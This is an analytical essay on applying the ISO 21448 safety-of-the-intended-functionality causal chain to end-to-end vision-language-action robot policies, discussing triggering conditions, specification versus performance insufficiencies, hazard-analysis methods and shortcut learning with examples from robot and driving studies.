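# Locating functional insufficiencies inside end-to-end robot policies

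## The causal chain in ISO 21448 and the end-to-end robot policy

ISO 21448 is an international standard on road vehicles that behave hazardously although nothing in them has broken, a subject engineers call the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in June 2022 to complement ISO 26262, which covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 explains hazardous behavior by a causal chain in which a condition on the road activates an insufficiency in the system, and the insufficiency contributes to behavior that can end in harm.

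An end-to-end robot policy is one learned network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, directly into motor commands. It has no separate perception module or planner, so an engineer applying the ISO 21448 causal chain to it has to ask what it would mean to locate the insufficiency in one part of the network rather than another.

### The links of the chain

ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as a state in which functional insufficiencies, whether in the intended functionality itself or in the way developers implemented it, cause no hazards that carry an unreasonable risk. An example in Clause 3, which contains the standard's vocabulary, covers most of the causal chain. A car with automated emergency braking is travelling on a highway. The system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes at "X g for Y seconds".

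The chain starts with a *triggering condition*, a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behavior. A scenario is a sequence of scenes in time, and a scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them. In the braking example, the triggering condition is whatever leads to the misidentification on that highway. ISO doesn't specify it, but it could be low sun or a sign at an odd angle. Several conditions may also build up gradually before the system reacts.

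The triggering condition activates a *functional insufficiency*, which can be one of two kinds. An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behavior when a triggering condition activates it. ISO's examples are an adaptive cruise control that follows too closely because its headway distance specification is incomplete, and a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A *performance insufficiency* is a limitation of technical capability with the same effect, such as the limited range of a sensor. ISO puts the emergency brake in this second category and suggests that the limitation is low perception accuracy or misclassification by the algorithm.

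*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), an analysis of automated driving, applies the same terms to a car passing parked vehicles. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in an occluded area. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do, and the corresponding insufficiency of specification is that the specification left out occluded areas. The remedy is to require that the training data contain labeled occluded areas.

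The effect of an activated insufficiency depends on the level at which the analyst describes it. At the level of the whole vehicle, it leads directly to hazardous behavior. At the level of an element, a part that the analysis treats as a unit with its own output, it leads to an *output insufficiency*, which contributes to hazardous behavior of the vehicle either by itself or together with output insufficiencies of other elements. If the emergency brake consists of a camera, a classifier and a braking function, the output insufficiency is the classifier's label "vehicle" on a road sign, and the braking function responds correctly to that label. ISO calls an element's insufficiency *single-point* if it leads directly to hazardous behavior and *multiple-point* if it does so only together with insufficiencies of other elements.

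Clause 3 has no separate entry for *hazardous behavior*. Developers can specify what counts as hazardous in an acceptance criterion, using physical parameters such as deceleration and duration. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behavior at vehicle level, and *harm*, a term from ISO 26262, means injury to people or damage to their health. Sudden braking injures nobody on an empty highway, but it may if a truck is close behind and nobody regains control in time. ISO treats the traffic situation and the lack of control as factors contributing to the harm, but not as its source.

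The chain has a second branch for misuse. In ISO's example, a highway assistant steers wrongly while the driver is inattentive, and the camera meant to detect the inattention fails. Harm occurs only if both insufficiencies, each with its own triggering condition, coincide with the driver's lapse.

Under Clause 3, a suspected weakness is only a *potential* functional insufficiency until an analyst establishes that it can contribute to hazardous behavior. The same qualifier applies to triggering conditions. An odd pattern inside a neural network therefore starts out as a potential insufficiency at most, and only evidence about behavior can establish it as more.

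### Insufficiencies and faults

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning behavior caused by random hardware failures or by systematic failures, such as those caused by a software bug. It assumes that the intended functionality is safe and that danger comes from deviating from it. ISO 21448 does not make that assumption, and it covers hazardous behavior in systems that have no fault. The causes ISO lists include the inability to perceive the environment correctly, a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and unexpected behavior due to the decision-making algorithm. ISO adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

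The border between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but separates the two because they call for different measures. For a learned network, the distinction still matters in practice. An engineer can find a fault by comparing the system with its design, as when a wire that should conduct does not. When a network misclassifies a road sign, there is no such discrepancy to find, because every weight has the value that training gave it and every multiplication is correct.

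### Guidance by sensing, planning and actuation

The clause titles of ISO 21448 follow the classical division of an automated vehicle into sensing, planning and acting. Clause 4.2.3 is titled "Sense-Plan-Act model". In Clause 7, on identifying potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions, 7.3.2 covers planning algorithms and 7.3.3 sensors and actuators. Clause 10, on the evaluation of known scenarios, covers sensing verification in 10.3, planning algorithm verification in 10.4 and actuation verification in 10.5, followed by verification of the integrated system in 10.6.

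This arrangement suits systems like the one in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026). Its detector takes a point cloud from a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser light, and outputs a three-dimensional box for each object it recognizes. A motion planner then uses the boxes to plan the vehicle's path and speed. People can check a box without knowing how the car then drove, by comparing it with the cars that annotators marked in the dataset. A detection is wrong if it matches none of these cars, for example because the box is empty or has the wrong position or size. An analyst can thus establish that perception failed in a particular frame before examining the planner.

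### Scope and status of the standard

ISO 21448 applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and to functions that depend on situational awareness from complex sensors and algorithms, especially emergency interventions and driving automation from Level 1 (assistance) to Level 5 (full automation). It excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, cybersecurity threats, deliberate abuse, and hazards that come directly from the technology, such as eye damage from a laser beam. It also doesn't cover tabletop robot arms, but its causal chain is not specific to road vehicles. An analyst can apply the chain to a robot by reading "vehicle level" as the level of the complete robot.

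A second edition is in preparation. DIN, the German standards institute, lists 14 October 2025 as the start of the revision in its project entry, *Road vehicles*. The new text, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, in which experts on the responsible committee are still developing the content. The scope given with the draft is unchanged and covers only road vehicles.

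ISO is also extending SOTIF beyond road vehicles. *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), numbered ISO/CD 6135, entered consultation as a committee draft on 19 May 2026. It is intended to cover automated earth-moving machines at autonomy levels L1 to L5, but not machines that continue learning after development. Neither draft has a later stage on record.

The position is less clear for robots. The abstract of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a committee draft for legged and self-balancing machines, does not mention SOTIF. The abstract of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a final draft awaiting approval, mentions functional safety. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) reports that there is still limited coordination on standards for testing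 and deploying embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through robots and other machines. This evidence suggests that a robot developer who uses the chain today is borrowing it from the car industry.

### How an end-to-end policy works

*AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute to assessing the safety of AI robots, defines an end-to-end architecture as one that merges the modules for recognizing the environment, making judgments, and generating and controlling motion into a single or unified model that learns the whole path from input to output. The guide leaves vision-language-action models, the main type of end-to-end policy discussed below, to later editions.

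A vision-language-action (VLA) model is an end-to-end policy built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. Two examples are Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes how both are built.

Each cycle of such a policy begins with the inputs, which in Wulff and Cangelosi's experiments are two camera views (one from the robot's wrist, one of the table), a written instruction, and the joint state, a list of numbers describing the robot's current posture. The model divides the images into patches and the instruction into words or parts of words, and converts each piece into a *token*, a long list of numbers.

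The image and text tokens pass through the vision-language network, or backbone. In π0.5, the backbone combines a 400-million-parameter image encoder with a 2.6-billion-parameter language model. GR00T N1.7 uses Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. These networks are transformers, which consist of a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes a change to every token's numbers and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The numbers computed at a given layer for a given input are that layer's *activations*. Experimenters can record activations or overwrite them while the network runs.

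Tokens exchange information through *attention*. For each token, an attention layer computes weights over other tokens and mixes in their content in proportion to the weights. The token for "bowl" can therefore take up content from the image patches that show a bowl. A mask can prevent one group of tokens from taking up content from another.

VLA models differ in the next step, which produces motion. Some assign discrete actions to entries in the language model's vocabulary and output *action tokens* much as a chatbot outputs words. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 instead have an *action expert*, an additional transformer that generates an *action chunk*, a short sequence of motor commands. In π0.5, the expert has 300 million parameters and shares attention with the backbone throughout the stack of layers. In GR00T N1.7, it has 32 layers that alternate between self-attention, where its own tokens exchange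 information, and cross-attention, where they draw on the backbone's output. By default, the expert can attend to the language tokens only in every fourth layer.

Both experts learn by flow matching, a method that trains a network to turn random noise into an action. Training takes a chunk x₁ from a recorded demonstration and blends it with noise x₀ in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

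The expert receives the blend xₜ, the value of t and the backbone's activations, which Wulff and Cangelosi write as o. From these it predicts x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated action. The training loss is the squared error of this prediction, so it measures only the motion and has no term for whether the backbone has located the bowl. When the robot is working, the expert starts from pure noise and follows its predictions step by step to a finished chunk.

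The robot then executes the chunk, or the first part of it, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or time runs out. One complete run is called a *rollout*. Since every movement changes what the cameras record next, an early error can lead the robot into a scene that no demonstration contained. The last error in a rollout may therefore result from an earlier one.

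Much of the research on these models uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm manipulates household objects according to written instructions. Some of its task suites vary the layout, the objects or the goal. Another suite, LIBERO-10, has ten longer tasks, each with several steps. Wulff and Cangelosi used a public set of LIBERO-10 demonstrations containing 378 episodes and roughly 101,000 time steps, and sampled 10,000 of those steps at random.

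Simulation has an advantage for this kind of analysis because only a simulation can model the complete, objective scene, as ISO alludes to in its definition of a scene. Real-world sensors deliver an incomplete and possibly erroneous projection of it. In LIBERO, for example, an experimenter knows exactly where the bowl is. Simulation is weaker for establishing the hazard later in the causal chain, because a failed rollout in LIBERO shows only that the task failed. It takes a further argument to show that the same failure would be hazardous on a real robot.

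The sense-plan-act model fits a VLA model only partly. The backbone resembles sensing and the action expert resembles actuation, in that the expert has access to the images and the instruction only through the backbone. But the backbone passes on a large array of activations, not a list of objects and positions, and no specification defines what the array should contain for a given scene. In π0.5, the two parts share attention across the layers, so there is no single point of handover. Neither model has a dedicated module for matching words to objects; according to Wulff and Cangelosi, that ability emerges implicitly from the backbone's training and any later fine-tuning.

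An analyst can still treat the whole policy as one element and call a bad action chunk its output insufficiency, and whether the standard requires anything finer is open to argument. But this is not much help to someone who has to repair the robot. Suppose an arm reaches for the place where an object stood a moment ago. The camera images are good and the motors obey their commands. No stage in between has its own output, like the label on the road sign, that an engineer could read and find to be wrong, so it is unclear where the insufficiency lies.

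## Whether the chain can be analyzed without internal stages

A skeptic can turn this difficulty into an argument that nobody can locate an insufficiency inside an end-to-end policy at all:

1. An analyst identifies an insufficiency of an element through the output of that element.
2. An end-to-end policy has no meaningful output before the motor command.
3. Therefore, an analyst cannot identify any insufficiency inside an end-to-end policy.

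The causal chain in ISO 21448 partly supports the premise about outputs, since an element contributes to hazardous behavior only through its output insufficiency. Two safety papers support the premise about end-to-end policies. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies which map observations directly to actions lack the granularity and interpretability that traditional safety analysis needs. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), a study by engineers at NVIDIA, goes further and states that networks with millions of interacting parameters have no clear causal chains. Both papers still propose ways to analyze such systems.

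### The whole network as one element

One reply is that a SOTIF analysis is still possible even if the conclusion is right. The chain that ISO describes also applies to the complete vehicle, without dividing it into elements. To analyze a robot arm this way, the analyst needs a condition, a rollout in which the arm misbehaves under that condition, and a criterion for what counts as hazardous.

The analyst can also keep the division into elements and treat the whole network as one element, alongside the cameras and motor controllers. If a bad action chunk leads directly to hazardous behavior, the network has a single-point functional insufficiency, and the analyst can then name every link in the chain.

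Several groups already test learned systems as a whole. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) defines a triggering condition by the outcome alone. A simulator runs a scenario from time 0 to time T, while a function g tracks whether the autonomous system (AS) respects a safety constraint. The scenario is a triggering condition if, at any time t during the run,

g(AS(t)) < 0

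The definition does not depend on how many modules a system has. *When and How Severely* (2026), on VLA models that drive cars, found that no single noise threshold fits all driving scenarios. It recommends recording, for each scenario, the noise level at which the model leaves its safety envelope and a distribution of how far outside it goes. Before making any assumption about the software, *What's Really Different with AI?* identified the car's inability to predict hidden pedestrians, and one of its remedies was to specify what the car must be able to do in such a scene.

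Findings like these are enough to apply some of the measures in Clause 8 of ISO 21448, which include functional restrictions and handing over authority. If a robot arm knocks over glasses in dim light, its operator can forbid its use in dim light without knowing anything about the network.

System-level findings are much less useful for another measure in the same clause, modifying the system. In the glass example, the system-level analysis finds only that the policy cannot avoid glasses in dim light, which restates the failure without giving a cause. The image encoder may barely distinguish a transparent glass from a dark table. In that case, the arm may also hit a glass on a white tablecloth in full daylight, and a better camera could help. Alternatively, the glass may have stood on the left in every dimly lit demonstration, and the policy may have learned to reach along the right whenever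 the room is dark. The arm would then avoid glasses on the left and hit those on the right, and a better camera would not help. The system-level finding is the same in both cases, but the other triggering conditions and the remedy differ.

Treating the network as one element also changes which insufficiencies count as single-point and which as multiple-point. Suppose a car's detector places obstacles slightly too far away, its planner leaves slightly too small a margin, and only the two together cause a collision. Both insufficiencies are multiple-point, and an engineer can choose which to correct. If one network does both jobs, the same two weaknesses count as one single-point insufficiency. An insufficiency of the network can be multiple-point only if an element outside it, such as a monitor that stops a robot arm, also has to fall short.

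### Insufficiencies that an analyst can read from a design

An engineer can find a sensor's limited range in its datasheet before the sensor has missed anything, so the premise that analysts identify insufficiencies through an element's output is too strong.

Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, analyzed a trajectory planner for highway driving in this way. The planner uses model predictive control (MPC). Every 50 milliseconds, it takes new data and solves an optimization problem to find the best trajectory for the next six seconds, subject to constraints such as avoiding other vehicles. Conrad and Schildbach assumed that the planner's inputs are always correct, which removes perception from the analysis. They also required the planner to deliver, within 30 milliseconds, a trajectory that the car can follow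 and that does not lead to a collision.

The analysis produced 40 triggering conditions and 14 functional insufficiencies, several of which follow from the design. Because the planner looks only six seconds ahead, a car on a stretch of the Autobahn without a speed limit may be going too fast to stop for a traffic jam that begins just beyond this horizon. The planner also uses a linear approximation of tire forces, so on sudden ice or oil it may plan a trajectory that the car cannot drive. Other insufficiencies are omissions, such as the lack of a requirement that cars in a traffic jam form a lane for ambulances.

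The optimization solver returns a diagnostic flag with each result, which provided further clues. A flag meaning that no feasible trajectory exists points to conditions such as a wrong-way driver. Conrad and Schildbach knew of no specific triggering condition for a flag meaning that the solver has failed for numerical reasons.

Many of the findings point to a part of the design that engineers can change. The planner and the controller that follows its trajectory could work against each other and make the car oscillate, so Conrad and Schildbach keep the first four steps of the previous trajectory unchanged. This lengthens the reaction time to 200 milliseconds, which they consider acceptable because human drivers typically need 600 to 1,000. They also penalize hard braking in the optimization problem to protect a vehicle that follows too closely.

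This analysis has only been done on paper, so extreme combinations of wind, friction and tire properties remain potential triggering conditions until somebody simulates them. For many conditions taken from the literature, such as dirty lane markings, Conrad and Schildbach could not say whether they activate an insufficiency in the planner or elsewhere in the system. Separate stages make it possible to attribute a failure to one part, but doing so still takes work.

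An end-to-end policy has a few limits that are equally easy to read. If a policy executes each action chunk to the end without using new images, the length of the chunk shows how long the arm will move without reacting to a change in the scene, a limit comparable to the planner's six-second horizon. But most of what determines the policy's behavior is in its weights, not in assumptions that an engineer wrote down, such as the linear tire forces. For example, nobody can identify a habit of reaching to the right by reading the more than three billion weights of π0.5.

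### What makes an intermediate output wrong

The skeptic's other premise depends on what "meaningful" means. The backbone of a VLA model passes on activations before the motor command is produced. ISO 26262 defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct value, but the analyst has no such correct value to compare the activations with.

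The SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM), which the University of Waterloo and the car supplier DENSO developed as a refinement of ISO's chain, applies this definition to the stages of an automated vehicle. For perception, the correct value is the ground truth, such as whether there is a car ahead. Planning has no ground truth, so engineers can only judge a plan by its quality or by how far it deviates from a desired policy. The same is true of prediction, where an error might be ruling out a turn that another driver could plausibly make.

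A planner's output has no ground truth, but Conrad and Schildbach analyzed a planner by setting requirements for it. The skeptic therefore asks for too much if only outputs with a ground truth count as meaningful. The activations of a VLA model have no meaning for the analyst because nobody has stated a requirement for them, and it is not obvious that anybody could. Some policies write out a plan before they act, which gives the analyst at least one intermediate output to check.

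STEAM also adds a time dimension to the chain, because the hazard comes from a pattern of errors over time. A single missed detection seldom matters, since the car can brake a little harder afterwards. In a robot policy, the next action chunk may likewise correct a bad one, so the analyst has to look at the sequence of chunks.

MoSAFE, the analysis method that accompanies STEAM, derives such patterns by working backward from the hazardous behavior. In its main example, a car travelling at 15 meters per second must stop for a stationary vehicle 117.5 meters ahead, and something interrupts the braking. In a simple model of the car's motion, interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision, whereas more than 3.57 seconds may cause one in the highest severity class. If the maneuver consists of 150 steps of 0.1 seconds each, the danger begins at 19 interrupted steps.

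The analyst then moves backward through the system to the tracker, which follows vehicles over time and bridges short gaps in detection, and from there to the detector. At each interface, the analyst looks for error sequences that would produce the hazardous pattern at the next interface downstream. MoSAFE tested this reasoning on a working driving system in a simulator by deleting detections before they reached the tracker. Its deliberately cautious model predicted that the car could tolerate 16 consecutive missed frames, and the car tolerated 23. It crashed in 17 of 100 runs with 24 missed frames and in every run with 27.

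Internal stages make this kind of evidence possible. The experimenters were able to change one message, leave the rest of the system alone and count the collisions because they knew what the message meant. In a VLA model, they could overwrite activations just as easily, but they would not know in advance which change corresponds to a missed glass.

MoSAFE also argues against insisting on causes. Its backward reasoning stops at the detector because a neural network's function is too complex to specify. Instead, engineers test how often the hazardous error pattern occurs under each combination of conditions, such as vehicle type, road layout and weather. The trigger may be a background detail or noise pattern that nobody can describe, and it may be infeasible to create an image that differs only in that respect. But if the error rate is acceptable under every combination, engineers can argue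 that the system is safe even if they don't know the trigger.

The same argument can be made for a whole VLA model, and it may be good enough for deciding whether to deploy the model. But the tests must cover the conditions the robot will meet, which is hard to ensure if nobody knows which conditions matter. The argument also gives engineers little guidance when the rate is too high, because the rate applies to the entire network rather than to a single element they could work on, such as a detector.

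Analyzing a system by its stages also has limits. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* presents its results as findings about the detector rather than about scenarios, because tracking, sensor fusion and motion planning lie between the detector and any hazardous behavior. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) points to the growing dependence between modules. A car's perception improves if it can draw on an understanding of the situation, but that understanding depends on perception. Circular reasoning between the modules can then lead to undesirable behavior even if every value that crosses an interface is permissible. Checking such a system module by module can miss this, so the difference between a staged system and an end-to-end policy is partly one of degree.

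### Modules and blocks in place of stages

Analysts who want more than a system-level finding have looked for other ways to divide a learned system. Some start from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which describes a system as a control loop. The analyst lists unsafe control actions, such as a braking command that comes too late, then works out what could cause them. Conventional STPA represents an end-to-end driving system as a single controller with no internal structure.

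*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types of end-to-end driving system. A monolithic system uses one model from sensors to actuators. A modular system keeps submodules for different functions, with explicit interfaces between them, but trains them jointly. The paper's method addresses only modular systems, and by its definition a policy like π0.5 is closer to the monolithic type.

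UniSTPA replaces the single controller with modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. It also extends the control loop to the system's development, from information gathering and data preparation through training and verification to deployment. A developer's decision can therefore be an unsafe control action. The case study of a Level 3 highway driving function lists 14 representative unsafe control actions, 11 of which occur before deployment. One of them is training that leaves the perception module poor at detecting small obstacles such as lost cargo. Kou and colleagues name three possible causes: too few examples in the training data, poor annotation, and a network architecture that extracts the features of small moving objects poorly.

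A list like this is useful for deciding what to test. But it comes from reasoning about a system rather than from measurements on a trained network, so it cannot show which, if any, of the three causes is present in a particular car. The part about development applies to VLA models, whose developers also choose data and training objectives. One entry in the case study, training that favors efficient cruising over safety at merges, doesn't depend on modules. The analysis of modules applies less well to these models, because it starts from interfaces that a monolithic policy does not have.

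Pitale and colleagues instead use the blocks of the network's architecture. Their method, HySAFE-AI, adapts two established techniques. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each part of a system could fail and with what effect. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. An end-to-end network is a single node in a conventional fault tree, but HySAFE-AI splits this node into blocks if analysts have enough access to the architecture.

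The case study uses a reference architecture assembled from GAIA-2 and GenAD, two generative models for driving. Its blocks include an encoder that compresses camera images, a denoiser that refines the compressed representation, and a trajectory planner. The analysts assign typical failures of AI systems to the blocks and match them to the traditional vocabulary of FMEA, in which a hallucinated pedestrian is an "incorrect value". They then calculate a risk priority number (RPN) for each failure:

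RPN = S × O × D

Each failure is rated from 1 to 10 for severity (S), how often it occurs (O) and how hard it is to detect (D), and the three ratings are multiplied. Hallucination in a denoiser that stores its activations at reduced precision scores 9 × 7 × 4 = 252, tied for the highest score in the analysis with mistaken predictions of how other road users will move.

Pitale and colleagues propose adding a monitor that detects uncertain or unfamiliar situations, an evaluator that uses rules and physics to reject unsafe trajectories, and an arbitrator that selects a trajectory that passed both checks. With a suitable monitor, the denoiser's score falls to 9 × 7 × 1 = 63.

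These numbers are expert judgments, and every reduction in the case study comes from a lower value of D, the difficulty of detection. The denoiser still hallucinates as often as before. Even a training change meant to reduce errors from low precision lowers only D, although one would expect it to make the failure rarer. Each block has an input and an output, but in a learned network the name of a block is only a hypothesis about what it does. Pitale and colleagues report no experiment to establish that phantom pedestrians originate in the denoiser and not in the encoder.

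The monitor turns a single-point failure in the fault tree into a dual-point or multiple-point failure, because an accident now requires both the planner and the monitor to fall short. This improvement doesn't require locating an insufficiency inside the network. But under ISO's definition of a multiple-point insufficiency, a single triggering condition can activate the insufficiencies of several elements at once. If glare makes a policy overlook a glass, a monitor that depends on the same camera may overlook it too.

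### Phases of the task in place of stages

A rollout can also be divided in time, which requires no access to the network. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this division to test robot manipulation policies in 97 risk scenarios, which cover hazards before, during and after the task. The benchmark separates safety from task success and shows when a violation occurs, but not which part of the policy is responsible, because the same network operates throughout.

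Senczyszyn and colleagues base a full hazard analysis on the phases of a mission. Their method, RL-STPA, is for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The analysts test the policy one phase at a time, even though it learns the whole mission at once. Since they have no control structure to examine, they search by experiment for loss scenarios, the circumstances in which unsafe actions occur and lead to a loss. For example, they vary the wind or add sensor noise and delays, then look for patterns in the failures.

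The case study is a simulated delivery drone in a forest, modeled on a small quadrotor. Its mission is takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and the published results concern obstacle avoidance. Without wind, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 runs. Its success rate fell to 95% in wind of 4.5 meters per second, 55% at 9 meters per second, and 40% at 18. Even without wind, the success rate fell to 90% when the drone faced a cluster of three trees.

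The success rate does not capture every hazard. All the calm runs with a single tree counted as successes, but in them the drone violated the required minimum distance of 0.25 meters, which the analysis classifies as a hazard. Twenty runs are also a small sample. A drone that fails on 14% of its flights has about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row.

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to avoidance maneuvers that were too weak or too strong. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 meters per second. This is a functional restriction, and the experiment supports limiting wind. But the limit may not be strict enough, because one run in twenty failed at exactly that wind speed.

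Senczyszyn and colleagues also propose training the drone for another 3 million time steps at each wind level, with an added penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They have not reported how the retrained drone performs. The proposal assumes that the drone fails because its training included too little wind. But a small quadrotor may also lack the thrust to hold its course in wind of 18 meters per second, which more training could not fix. ISO would call this a performance insufficiency caused by limited actuation, and the remedy would be stronger motors. The success rates fit both explanations. The researchers acknowledge that their method finds correlations between conditions and failures, and that a causal understanding of the network's decisions remains limited. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the wind constant and change either the training or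 the motors.

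## Specification and performance insufficiencies when behavior is learned from data

The drone that failed in strong wind may have had too little training or too weak a set of motors. ISO 21448 instead divides causes into insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. To apply this division, an analyst has to know what the specification is, but an end-to-end policy has no obvious one. The candidates are the written task, the demonstrations, the training loss and the instruction a user gives at run time.

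### What counts as the specification

The most natural reading of the standard is that the intended functionality is the written task. ISO defines intended functionality as specified functionality, and it counts requirements that engineers derive from later analyses as part of the specification, even if their organization calls them something else.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives requirements in this way for a component that detects road signs. The analysis starts from a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. It then derives a requirement that the component detect stop signs within 80 meters in 95% of frames, and from there a minimum mean average precision (a common accuracy score) of 0.90. Finally, it sets requirements for the training data, such as images for every feasible combination of rain, fog,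 glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs.

Robot tasks seldom come with this much detail. "Put the mug in the basket" leaves open how hard to grip and what to stay clear of. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers it infeasible to specify the correct output for every input in all but the most trivial applications. He recommends a contract that constrains the outputs instead:

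for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Whenever the input i satisfies the assumptions A, the machine-learning system's output M(i) must satisfy the guarantees G. In the mug example, A might cover any mug within reach, and G might require that the arm touch nothing else on the way.

Demonstrations supply much of what the written task omits. An engineer who wants the arm to hold mugs by the handle records demonstrations of that, so Burton reasonably describes training data as taking the place of a detailed specification. But if the data were literally the specification, there would be no standard for judging the data. A careless demonstration would be correct by definition, and every failure in an undemonstrated situation would be a gap in the specification. A finite set of recordings also fits many different policies, so it cannot determine which of them is right in a new scene.

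The training loss is more exact, but it is better described as a design choice, a means of meeting the specification. No developer wants a low loss for its own sake, and a policy can reach a low loss on its demonstrations and still hit a glass in a new scene. In flow matching the loss is a squared error, so a deviation of a given size adds as much to it in empty space as next to a glass. Whoever chooses this loss decides, perhaps without noticing, that both deviations matter equally.

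The user gives the instruction at run time, and it changes from one rollout to the next. It fits ISO's definition of a scenario, which includes goals such as staying between the lane markings. On this reading, "put the mug in the basket" is part of the scenario, and the same instruction in a kitchen with two mugs is a potential triggering condition. The specification would state which instructions the robot has to handle and how it should respond to any others.

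The written requirements, including those on data, therefore fit the standard best, so nobody can classify an insufficiency by examining the network alone. Two companies may sell robots with identical weights that knock over the same glass. If one company required its robot to avoid transparent objects and the other never mentioned them, the first has a performance insufficiency and the second has an insufficiency of specification.

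### Mugs, glasses and baskets

Suppose every demonstration shows mugs standing upright, and the arm drops one that is upside down. If the assumptions in the contract cover mugs in any orientation, the policy has a performance insufficiency, and the gap in the data is its probable cause. If the requirements omit orientation, they are incomplete, like ISO's specification that leaves out an uncommon road sign. A developer could also explicitly exclude upside-down mugs. The policy would then satisfy its contract, but people will still put mugs upside down, so the robot would need a way to recognize them and leave them alone.

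The policy may still succeed without demonstrations of upside-down mugs, because the backbone's pretraining images may have included them. The upside-down orientation remains a potential triggering condition until somebody tests it.

When a policy fails to notice an object that is in its training data, the failure looks like a clear performance insufficiency. For example, the arm may knock over a glass even though the requirements mention glasses and hundreds of demonstrations contain one. More demonstrations may not fix this, because part of the policy may be frozen during training. In the LIBERO experiments in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all parameters of π0.5, but in GR00T N1.7 they froze the vision encoder and the language backbone and trained mainly the parts that generate actions. If a frozen encoder barely registers transparent glass, more demonstrations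 cannot improve the information it passes to the rest of the policy.

The basket example is harder to classify. If the basket stands in the same place in every demonstration, the rules "move to the basket" and "move to this place" produce the same action in every frame and therefore the same loss. No object is missing from the data, and every demonstration is correct. Yet a policy that has learned to associate the word "basket" with that position will drop the mug on the empty table once somebody moves the basket. If the written task requires the robot to find the basket anywhere, the policy has a performance insufficiency. The written requirements for the dataset are also incomplete, because they don't include varying the basket's position.

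### Shortcut learning and causal confusion

Going to the usual place is an example of *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. *Causal confusion* is a related problem in imitation learning. The policy bases its actions on something that accompanied the demonstrator's action, or even resulted from it, instead of on what caused it.

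De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a camera films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on these recordings can learn to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the driver's braking very well. When the policy drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car does not brake for a pedestrian. A policy that could not see the dashboard would have had to learn when to brake from the road.

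De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in video games and simulated control tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the policy's input. Policies with this extra information performed worse when they acted for themselves. More recordings of the same kind would not solve the problem, since the light accompanies braking in all of them. De Haan and colleagues proposed training a network that can work with many subsets of its inputs, and then finding the right subset by running the policy or asking an expert.

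Generalist robot policies can learn shortcuts from the way their training datasets are combined. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot datasets from many laboratories. They attribute shortcuts to low diversity within the individual datasets and large differences between them. For example, if one laboratory had filmed only pouring, from the left, and another only stacking, from the right, a policy could infer the task from the camera angle and ignore the instruction. They also found that well-chosen augmentation of existing data reduces shortcut learning and helps π0, the predecessor of π0.5, generalize better in simulation and on real robots.

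To find out which visual cues π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 depend on, Suh and colleagues made parts of the simulated scene invisible to one of the two cameras. The hidden objects stayed in place, and the robot could still collide with them. They ran 150 rollouts per condition, using policies that received no joint state. With everything visible, the policies succeeded in about 95% of rollouts. Hiding the objects from the scene camera reduced success to between 36.0% and 57.3%. Hiding them from the wrist camera reduced it to between 0% and 2.7%, although the scene camera still showed every object.

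This shows a strong dependence on the wrist camera, but not necessarily a shortcut. It is sensible to rely on a close view of the mug while the fingers are closing, and a wrist image without any objects is unlike the training images. The same caution applies to the arm's appearance. When the scene camera no longer showed the arm's links and the palm of the gripper, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of rollouts, but a version that also received the joint state succeeded in 63.3%. The policy apparently used the image of the arm largely to locate its gripper, which it needs to do.

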